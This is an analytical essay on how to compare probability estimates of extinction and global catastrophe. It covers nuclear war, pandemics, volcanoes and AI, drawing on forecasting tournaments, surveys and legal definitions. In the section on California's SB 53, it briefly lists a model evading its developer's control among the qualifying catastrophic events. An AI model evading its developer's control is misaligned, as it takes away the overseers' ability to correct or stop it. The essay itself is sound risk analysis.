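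Pamlin and Armstrong's report contains another reversal. For most hazards, it gives two probabilities. The first is for an "infinite threshold", an impact that could set off a chain of events leading to collapse and then to something worse. The second is for an "infinite impact", which means extinction or a collapse without recovery. Rowe and Beard list both figures.

| Hazard, next 100 years | Infinite threshold | Infinite impact | Second figure divided by first |
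|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 1 in 50,000 |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 1 in 100 |

A global pandemic is five times as likely as synthetic biology to pass the lower threshold, but synthetic biology is a hundred times as likely to have an infinite impact. Nuclear war and a pandemic are equally likely to pass the lower threshold, but nuclear war is fifty times as likely to have an infinite impact.

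Analysing only severity can also produce a bad ranking. Rowe and Beard consider ranking hazards by their worst possible outcome and object that this ignores how likely each hazard is. Such a ranking also can't distinguish between hazards that could all cause extinction, since presumably every extinction of humanity is equally bad.

### Hazard frequencies presented as existential risks

For natural hazards, researchers often have a record of how frequently events occur, so it is tempting to use that frequency as the size of the risk. Rowe and Beard's list includes a 2016 article by Phil Torres called *How likely is an existential catastrophe?* Torres wrote that an eruption able to cause a "volcanic winter" happens about once every 50,000 years. That is about 0.2% a century:

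100 / 50,000 = 0.2%

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by a supervolcano at 0.01% over the next century. If the chance of a volcanic winter in that time really is 0.2%, Ord's figure implies that about one in twenty volcanic winters would cause an existential catastrophe. Treating the 0.2% as the chance of an existential catastrophe would make eruptions a greater risk than nuclear war, for which Ord gives 0.1%.

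Even one in twenty may be too high for extinction alone. *Extinction of the human species* reports that volcanologists doubt a single eruption could cause it. If one volcanic winter in a thousand caused extinction, the probability of that outcome would be 0.0002% a century. The frequency of such eruptions is also uncertain. The review cites a range from one Toba-sized eruption every 60,000 years to one every 6 million years, or 0.17% to 0.0017% a century.

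Rowe and Beard's list also includes a NASA estimate that the asteroid 2013 TV135 had a 1 in 63,000 chance of hitting the Earth. An impact would have released about 16 times as much energy as the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. That could have been a terrible disaster, but nothing in the estimate suggests that it would have ended civilisation. In another entry on the list, Bostrom says an asteroid would have to be considerably more than a kilometre across to pose an existential risk.

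### Measures that limit harm get no credit

Participants in the Oxford survey suggested making disasters less severe by building refuges, making society more resilient, and preparing for whole categories of disaster instead of individual types. Some wanted to reduce the number of nuclear weapons below the level at which a war could cause an existential catastrophe. These measures need not make a disaster less likely, so an analyst who looks only at hazard probabilities would give them no credit.

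Suppose that a supervolcano has a 0.2% chance of erupting this century and that 5% of such eruptions would cause a collapse. Food reserves would reduce the 5% to 2%.

- without reserves: 0.2% × 5% = 0.01%
- with reserves: 0.2% × 2% = 0.004%

The reserves reduce the risk of collapse by 60%, but the hazard probability is 0.2% with or without them. Since nobody knows how to stop a large eruption, an analyst who considered only the hazard probability might conclude that nothing could be done about this risk.

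For hazards that people can prevent, analysing only the probability also favours prevention over preparation. Suppose a government can afford a programme to prevent nuclear war or one to prepare for it, but not both, and that nuclear war has a 5% chance of occurring and a 10% chance of causing a collapse if it does.

| Programme | Chance of war | Chance of collapse if war occurs | Chance of collapse through war |
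|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| Diplomacy | 4.5% | 10% | 0.45% |
| Food reserves | 5% | 6% | 0.30% |

The food reserves reduce the risk of collapse four times as much as diplomacy does. Someone who looked only at the chance of war would choose diplomacy and think the reserves were useless.

Analysing only the probability can even favour a policy that raises the overall risk. For example, larger nuclear arsenals might deter some wars but make the remaining ones more destructive. If they reduced the chance of war from 5% to 4% but raised the chance that a war would cause a collapse from 2% to 5%, the risk of collapse would double, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

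The conditional probability of the outcome reflects these effects, but it doesn't count lives saved if the death toll stays above the threshold. Expected severity, a risk curve or a model of lost future value can include those lives. According to Aird, Denkenberger's model also estimates how much planning and research on alternative foods would reduce the loss.

### The uncertainty that disappears

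An analyst who studies a hazard closely can seem to know more about its outcome than anyone does. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 4% a year, based on about ten pandemics in 250 years. If pandemics occur independently and at a constant rate, ten events give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7% a year for that rate.

The same ten pandemics are much weaker evidence about the chance that a pandemic would cause a collapse. None of them did, but even if a quarter of all such pandemics caused a collapse, there would be a 6% chance of ten in a row without one (0.75¹⁰). The record is therefore compatible with a conditional probability of 20% or of one in a million. Reporting only the 2–7% range leaves out nearly all the uncertainty about the risk of collapse.

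An analyst can also hide this uncertainty by using a single guess for the second term. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk from research on viruses that could cause a pandemic. They began with an annual chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident in the United States would cause one. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research took place in the United States. This gave a range of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. Finally, they assumed that one in ten thousand of these pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe:

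- low estimate: 0.016% × 1/10,000 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ a year
- high estimate: 0.8% × 1/10,000 = 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year

The high estimate is fifty times the low one, and all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the pandemic itself. Millett and Snyder-Beattie called the one in ten thousand a conservative guess, but they used it as a single figure, so it adds nothing to the range. Suppose a range that better reflected its uncertainty ran from one in a million to one in a thousand. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends would give a final range that spans a factor of 50,000. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying ranges in this way makes the result too wide, because both terms are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined range spans a factor of about 2,800, which is still far more than fifty.

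The hazard's probability is sometimes more uncertain than the missing severity term. A 2013 study by Anthony Barrett and colleagues gave a 90% confidence interval of 0.001% to 7% for the annual chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia. The upper figure is 7,000 times the lower. If the chance that such a war would cause a collapse were between 1% and 30%, including it would raise that ratio only to about 13,000. Here, better estimates of the hazard probability would narrow the result more than better estimates of severity.

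Rowe and Beard suggest that estimators say how confident they are in each probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. Its confidence ratings combine the quality of the evidence with how far experts agree. An analyst could rate the two terms separately to show readers which number to question first, for example by giving "medium confidence" that a large eruption has a 0.2% chance of occurring this century and "low confidence" that 5% of such eruptions would cause a collapse.

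People's guesses about extreme outcomes can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. titotal quotes an experiment in which members of the public gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the researchers gave examples of very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower, so at least one of the two medians must be badly wrong.

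Ranking hazards by probability alone assumes that every hazard has the same chance of causing the outcome if it occurs. In the Oxford survey, the implied chance of extinction, given a million deaths, was 600 times as high for AI as for a natural pandemic. A severity estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten would be better than assuming the two were equal. Still, a guess about severity could spoil a sound estimate of probability, and titotal goes further and thinks that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. This is a good reason to publish the two terms separately.

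### When the probability is enough

A published figure may already be the probability of an outcome such as extinction. The extinction column of the Oxford survey, for example, needs no adjustment for severity if the reader wants the probability of extinction. Multiplying its figure for nuclear war by the chance that such a war would cause extinction would count that chance twice.

Hazard probabilities are also enough to compare the risks from two hazards that would do the same expected harm if they occurred. Suppose two asteroids have the same size and speed and, if they hit the Earth, would be equally likely to hit any given place. If one is three times as likely to hit the Earth, it poses three times the risk. Equal severity is a much stronger assumption for different kinds of hazard.

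A government choosing between two ways to prevent the same hazard can often ignore severity, but only if both would prevent events of similar average severity. Suppose one treaty would reduce the chance of nuclear war from 5% to 4% and another would reduce it to 4.5%. If the wars they prevent are equally severe on average, the first treaty prevents twice as much expected harm. But if the first would prevent only small wars that kill 10 million people on average, while the second would prevent wars that kill a billion, the first prevents 100,000 expected deaths and the second prevents 5 million.

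- first treaty: 1% × 10 million = 100,000 expected deaths prevented
- second treaty: 0.5% × 1 billion = 5 million expected deaths prevented

The second treaty would then be fifty times as valuable. The government would also need to know the severity to decide whether either treaty was a better use of its effort than, say, preventing malaria.

A very low hazard probability can make it unnecessary to analyse severity, because the outcome probability can't be higher than the hazard probability. *Extinction of the human species* reports that exploding stars and similar events seriously affect the Earth about once every 250 to 500 million years. Even if every such event killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be at most 0.00004% a century. That is 1/2,500 of Ord's estimate for nuclear war, so someone deciding which of the two deserves more attention doesn't need to study how many people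 would survive an exploding star.

Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the probability or the severity, as in Baum's example of an action with no downside. He therefore thinks quantification arguably matters only when it can change a decision. He adds that people often make important decisions about these risks without numbers. In his view, part of doing risk analysis well is knowing when a good analysis is worth the effort.

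Most actions have a downside, since they take at least some money or attention. In a newsletter about the same paper, Baum also wrote that many decisions could depend on how people quantify the risks. An analyst can check whether a particular decision depends on this by calculating how high the unknown term would have to be to change it.

Suppose a food programme costs $10 billion and would save 100 million lives if a nuclear war caused a global famine. The chance of war is 5%, and the government is willing to spend $1 million to save a life. If *P* is the chance that a war would cause the famine, the programme is worth

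5% × *P* × 100 million × $1 million = *P* × $5 trillion

This is more than the cost if *P* is above 0.2%. An optimist who puts *P* at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 50% should both support the programme, without needing to settle their disagreement first. If the programme cost $1 trillion, the benefit would exceed the cost only if *P* were above 20%. The optimist and the pessimist would then disagree about whether to support it, and it would be worth paying for better research on what happens after a nuclear war.

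## Comparing estimates that may measure different outcomes

Comparing two probabilities makes sense only if they are probabilities of the same thing. Two figures for "existential risk from AI" may differ because one author is more worried than the other, or because one means extinction by 2100 and the other means a permanent loss of human control at any time. A reader should rule out the second explanation before believing the first. These steps do that in order:

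1. Find the outcome and its severity threshold. Use the original question or definition, because headings and abstracts are often looser.
2. Find the period, including the year in which it starts.
3. Find any condition that the estimate assumes, such as "if human-level AI exists".
4. Find the cause. A figure may cover every nuclear war or only accidental ones, and AI alone or all hazards together.
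5. Find the statistic and the people behind it. The figure may be one person's guess, a group's median, a group's mean or only a lower limit.
6. Convert one figure to match the other wherever the necessary numbers exist.
7. If the outcomes, conditions or causes still differ, don't compare the figures directly. At most, check whether one sets a limit on the other.

*Databases of existential risk estimates*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, similarly recommends being as precise as possible and not combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact.

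### Converting the period

Periods are the easiest difference to remove. If the chance of an event is *a* each year and stays the same, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

An annual risk of 0.2% therefore becomes 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18% a century. Multiplying 0.2% by 100 gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts a century with two events twice. To go the other way, the formula is

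*a* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

The 2008 Oxford survey's 19% chance of extinction before 2100 covered 92 years. It works out at 0.23% a year, or 20.5% a century.

Both formulas assume a constant risk, which is a poor assumption for new technology. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Extending that rate to 2100 gives about 0.1%, but the group's median for 2100 was 2.13%, more than twenty times as high, because they expected most of the danger to come after 2030. When an author gives figures for several dates, using the one nearest the date of comparison is better than converting.

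### Why catastrophe doesn't convert to extinction

No similar formula converts the probability of a global catastrophe into the probability of extinction, because the reader also needs the conditional probability that such a catastrophe kills everyone. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 18% a century, the chance of extinction is 1.8% when one in ten such catastrophes kills everyone and 0.018% when one in a thousand does. Without that conditional probability, the reader can conclude only that the chance of extinction is at most 18%.

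Estimates of different outcomes can still reveal a disagreement. Extinction is a kind of catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than catastrophe from the same cause in the same period. An author who gives a 1% chance of such a catastrophe therefore disagrees with one who gives a 3% chance of extinction. If the first had given 3% for catastrophe and the second 1% for extinction, they might agree completely.

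### Aird's database as a test

Michael Aird started Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates* partly because so many people relied on the 2008 Oxford survey. He hoped that a wider range of figures would stop readers from fixating on any one of them. He also warned that it is often hard to tell what an estimate measures, and several of his entries show why.

One estimate is the 0.2% a year used above, which *Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) derives from a version of the Doomsday Argument. The argument assumes that we are probably not among the very first humans who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so the number still to come is probably not vastly larger. Simpson's formula for the chance that humanity ends before another *B* births is *B* / (*B* + *r*), where *r* is the known number of past births.

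Beard and colleagues seemed to treat the 0.2% as a risk of extinction. Aird reasonably questioned this because Simpson calls it a "global catastrophic risk" in the abstract. But the abstract's wording is mistaken, and the body of the paper supports Beard and colleagues. There, Simpson calls the same figure an "extinction risk" and bases the argument on when births stop, so a disaster that left survivors to have children would not count.

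Converting this figure to 18% also adds some error. Simpson's own result for the rest of the century was 13%, which works out at 0.17% a year, or about 15% a century. The difference grows over longer periods. At a constant 0.2% a year, humanity would reach an even chance of having died out in about 350 years, whereas under Simpson's model it would take about 700.

The astronomer Martin Rees gave odds of "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive this century. Aird records the outcome correctly but lists it beside estimates of extinction. Simpson, however, cited Rees as predicting a 50% chance of human extinction, and described his own estimate of 13% as only slightly more optimistic. But someone could give civilisation a 50% chance of falling and still think extinction very unlikely.

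Listing estimates in the same column can tempt readers to average them. One version of Aird's database converts eight estimates of total risk to risk per century and gives their mean as 18.2%. The estimates come from Ord, MacAskill, Simpson, Rees, the Oxford survey, the philosopher John Leslie, the writer Willard Wells and the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Outcome | Estimates, converted to a century | Mean |
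|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Metaculus 1.3%, Leslie 6.9%, Simpson 18.1%, Oxford survey 20.5%, Wells 29.6% | 15.3% |
| Existential catastrophe | MacAskill 1.3%, Ord 17% | 9.1% |
| End of present civilisation | Rees 51.1% | 51.1% |

Leaving out Rees lowers the overall mean to 13.5%. Sorting the remaining estimates by outcome doesn't make the averages meaningful either, because they mostly reflect which people estimated which outcome. The mean for extinction is higher than the mean for existential catastrophe, even though extinction is normally a kind of existential catastrophe and so should be less likely. Two of the figures are also only lower limits on the risk, since Rees said "no better than" and Leslie said the chance of surviving five centuries was "perhaps as high as" 70%. The Metaculus entry is a median of 1%, while the same forecasters' mean was 8%.

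### A condition that disappears in copying

Another entry is an 18% chance that human-level AI will lead to an existential catastrophe. It comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey that 170 of 549 invited people answered in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked participants to assume that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Participants then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

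The 18% therefore assumes that the machines exist, and it has no end date. Aird correctly puts it on a separate sheet for conditional estimates, but the condition is easy to miss when someone quotes the number alone. He lists a similar estimate from a 2017 survey among the unconditional ones. The survey found a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run impact from "high-level machine intelligence", which also assumes that such machines exist.

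Removing the condition requires an estimate of the chance that the machines will exist. The median participant in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 90% chance that they would exist by 2075, and 90% × 18% is about 16%. Because this multiplies a median by a mean, it is only roughly the chance that the machines arrive by 2075 and eventually cause a catastrophe, possibly much later. It is simpler to compare the 18% with another conditional figure. Ord's 20% chance of losing control of the future, if we create something more intelligent than humanity, is a closer match than his overall 10% for AI.

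The 18% also depends on who answered. The mean was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among those at a conference on the philosophy of AI, 8% among the most cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. The first group gave 72 of the 170 answers, and weighting the four groups equally would lower the mean to 14%. The "one in three" chance in the survey's abstract also includes 13% for outcomes that are "on balance bad", so it has a lower severity threshold than the 18%.

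### Causes and copying errors

The hazard an estimate covers can also be unclear. Aird includes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the annual risk from pandemics and guesses, with some doubt, that it covers only natural ones. The estimate is for the risk from research on dangerous viruses, so anyone who compared it with Ord's figure for natural pandemics would be comparing different hazards.

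The same entry gives an upper limit of 8 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the 8 × 10⁻⁷ from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation. Two other figures differ by the same factor between lists. Aird lists 0.0001% for an "infinite impact" from synthetic biology, while Rowe and Beard list 0.01%. For James Fodor's estimate of existential risk from AI, Aird lists 0.05%, while Rose Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists 0.0005%. As a decimal, 0.05% is 0.0005, so someone probably added a percent sign without moving the decimal point. A hundredfold error is larger than many of the disagreements that researchers try to explain, so there is good reason to check the original first.

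### Six estimates for nuclear war

The Forecasting Research Institute listed six estimates for nuclear war, from 0.005% to 1.58%, to put its tournament results in context. It noted that each estimate was for a slightly different outcome. The table sorts the estimates by outcome and converts them to probabilities over a century.

| Outcome | Source and end date | Published | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
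| Extinction | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2100 | 1% | 1.1% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament experts, 2100 | 0.55% | 0.70% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | Tournament superforecasters, 2100 | 0.074% | 0.095% |
| "Infinite impact": extinction or collapse without recovery | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2115 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Existential catastrophe | Aird, 2100 | 1.58% | 2.0% |
| Existential catastrophe | Ord, 2120 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

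The highest published estimate is 316 times the lowest, and converting all the estimates to the same period widens the gap to 400 times. Among the three estimates of extinction, or something very close to it, the highest is only about 11 times the lowest. The two estimates of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of 20.

Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is the lowest, even though it covers a broader outcome than extinction. It implies that the chance of extinction alone is at most 0.005%, so the tournament's experts thought extinction at least 140 times as likely as Pamlin and Armstrong did. The different definitions can't explain that gap unless most of the outcomes the experts counted as extinction left a few thousand survivors who went on to rebuild.

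Ord's 0.1% and the superforecasters' 0.095% may not agree as closely as they appear to, because Ord's figure includes permanent collapse. His figure for extinction alone could be far lower than theirs. Aird and the tournament's experts might agree about extinction despite the threefold gap between their figures, if about a third of the existential catastrophes Aird had in mind were extinctions. Aird's figure is also for the "contribution" of nuclear risk to total existential risk, which might include wars that do their worst damage by making other hazards more dangerous.

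The institute observed that its forecasters' figures for extinction fell within the range of earlier estimates. This is true, but it is weak support for the figures, because the earlier estimates cover a mix of outcomes and span a factor of 316, so almost any answer would fall within their range.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoids many of these problems because two groups answered the same questions. In four stages from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The Forecasting Research Institute paid prizes for persuasive written arguments. It also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

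The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Some "extinctions" under this definition might not be permanent, given how few survivors Rodriguez thinks could repopulate the Earth. Hadshar compares the extinction forecasts with a Metaculus question that has a looser threshold, and notes the difference in a footnote. The question is about AI reducing the population by more than 95%, which could leave 400 million people alive.

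A single conversion factor would work badly, as the estimates for the two outcomes show. The estimates are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, and those for pathogens come from a survey of participants after the tournament.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophes for each extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| Causes not due to humans, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 |
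| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 |

For nuclear weapons, dividing the catastrophe figure by 54 gives the extinction figure. Doing the same for every risk would make the extinction figure about ten times too low for AI and about ten times too high for natural pathogens.

The experts' median for an AI catastrophe was 12%, more than five times the superforecasters' 2.13%. The experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%. Someone who took the 2.13% from one article and the 3% from another might wrongly conclude that the two groups nearly agreed.

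| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that hazard | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |

The disagreement between superforecasters and experts about extinction is almost the same size for both hazards but seems to have different origins. For AI, most of it comes from disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe. The medians imply similar chances of extinction if a catastrophe happens, 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. For nuclear weapons, the implied chances are about 2% and 7%, and this difference contributes more to the disagreement about extinction than the difference over catastrophe does. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the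 groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. The groups' forecasts for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by 2030 are consistent with this, at 4% for superforecasters and 4.5% for experts, though only four nuclear experts answered.

Even within the tournament, adding a condition to a question can coincide with a change in the outcome being estimated. In the later survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence had arisen by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%. Without that assumption, the same people's median for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225%. Hadshar concludes that the assumption more than quadrupled their estimate. But the later question, as she quotes it, refers to "human extinction" without naming a cause, and the full group of superforecasters had already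 given 1% for extinction from all causes without the assumption. Respondents probably had AI in mind, but some of the increase may come from the broader wording.

The 1% figure for all causes is about twice the sum of the separate extinction figures (0.47%). Participants may have expected other hazards to make up the difference. The medians for separate causes also don't have to add up to the median for all causes, so the gap is not a reliable estimate of the risk from unknown dangers.

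Nobody has shown whether superforecasters or experts are better at forecasting existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left both groups' views largely unchanged. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had done about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions were about the near term, so the results are limited evidence about forecasts for 2100.

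A 2023 follow-up shows how much the choice of question can affect how large a disagreement appears. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compared the forecasts of 11 people who were worried about AI with those of 11 sceptics. The outcome was extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which included a population below one million for at least a million years. The median probability of this outcome by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, a ratio of more than 160.

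When the institute asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as very low human well-being or the loss of half the population, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%. The groups still disagreed about extinction this century. The new question changed both the outcome and the period, so we can't tell from these medians alone which change narrowed the gap. Other answers suggest that timing accounted for much of it. The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

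### Newer surveys of AI risk

The closest update to the tournament's AI figures is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a panel survey from May and June 2026. It uses almost the same outcome, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, but reports the answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

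| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who thought the 2% and 10% scenarios equally likely, and ignored anything in between, would have an overall figure of 6% for 2100. No weighting of the two can reach the 12% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022. Different people answered, so the gap doesn't show that experts had become less worried. To show that, the panel would have to ask the same people the same question again.

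The cause of a catastrophe is also harder to identify than it was in 2022. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others regarded the main non-AI dangers as separate. If AI helped to plan a war that would have happened anyway, the first group might count it as an AI catastrophe and the second might not. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give different figures.

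*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much higher estimates from a three-round survey of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks from AI. They judged that if current practice continued, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" between 2025 and 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). That is more than twenty times the panel's 1% estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 in the rapid scenario.

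Most of the gap could come from the threshold for catastrophe. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that the study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". Axios gives this definition too, but opens its article with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions". A cyberattack that cost $110 billion and killed nobody would also qualify. People in the United States reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would pass $100 billion if counted as a single outcome.

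The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of a much less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster gave 70%. In 2022, though, superforecasters were less worried than experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. A claim that superforecasters are "less worried about AI" can therefore be judged only if it specifies the severity of the outcome.

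Both groups on the panel gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by 2031, assuming it happens at all. If "at all" means by 2050, the experts' unconditional chance of the event by 2031 is about 62% × 25%, or 16%.

Surveys with nearly identical wording can measure different things. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers used almost the same question and found a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience's mean was about three times the researchers' mean, but comparing it with their median makes the gap look tenfold. The Harvard question also included a note about "unimpeded" AI development, which respondents may have treated as a condition,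 and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

Lists of individual opinions are the hardest to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives estimates of AI "doom" from eight well-known people, ranging from 10% to 99.9%, and warns that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Many of the estimates have no end date. The paper lists the researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, while Aird lists him at about 10% in 2019. The 10% was his estimate of how much of the future's expected value we would lose by failing to align AI, in a narrow sense of "align", and he said he had made the number up. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that he became more pessimistic.

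### What the law calls catastrophic

Legal thresholds are lower again, because legislators want to regulate accidents and crimes that could plausibly happen soon. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the listed events, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

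The next table compares the thresholds with the death of all 8 billion people now alive.

| Definition | Deaths needed | Other ways to qualify | Deaths in an extinction, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 | Serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | 160 million |
| 2026 panel, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion in damage | 160 million |
| 2026 study of 24 risks, "catastrophic outcome" | More than 1 million | Over $100 billion in losses, or intangible impacts | 8,000 |
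| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | About 800 million | None | 10 |

The money and death thresholds within a definition also differ in how demanding they are. Thresholds of $1 billion and 50 deaths give a ratio of $20 million per death. The ratio is $2 billion per death for the 2026 panel and $100,000 for the study of 24 risks. An event is therefore much more likely to qualify through its cost in the study than in the panel's question, where a single bad accident could meet the death threshold while causing far less than $100 billion in damage.

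If a company reports that its models pose little "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it, this implies that they also pose little risk of causing extinction in one of the ways the law lists, since that would kill more than 50 people. The report doesn't cover a gradual loss of human control with no single incident. A high catastrophic risk, however, implies little about the risk of extinction. A 10% chance of an incident that kills 51 people is compatible with almost any chance of extinction below 10%, and a newspaper that reported it as "a 10% risk of catastrophe" would mislead most readers.

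### Writing an estimate so that others can compare it

"Experts put the existential risk from AI at 3%" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs. The wording doesn't even fit the tournament result behind it, which is about extinction and would miss a permanent dictatorship. A better sentence gives the people, the date, the statistic, the cause, the outcome, the period and any condition, and adds the lower threshold if the source has one:

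In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 29 AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of AI progress. The median probability that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was 12%.
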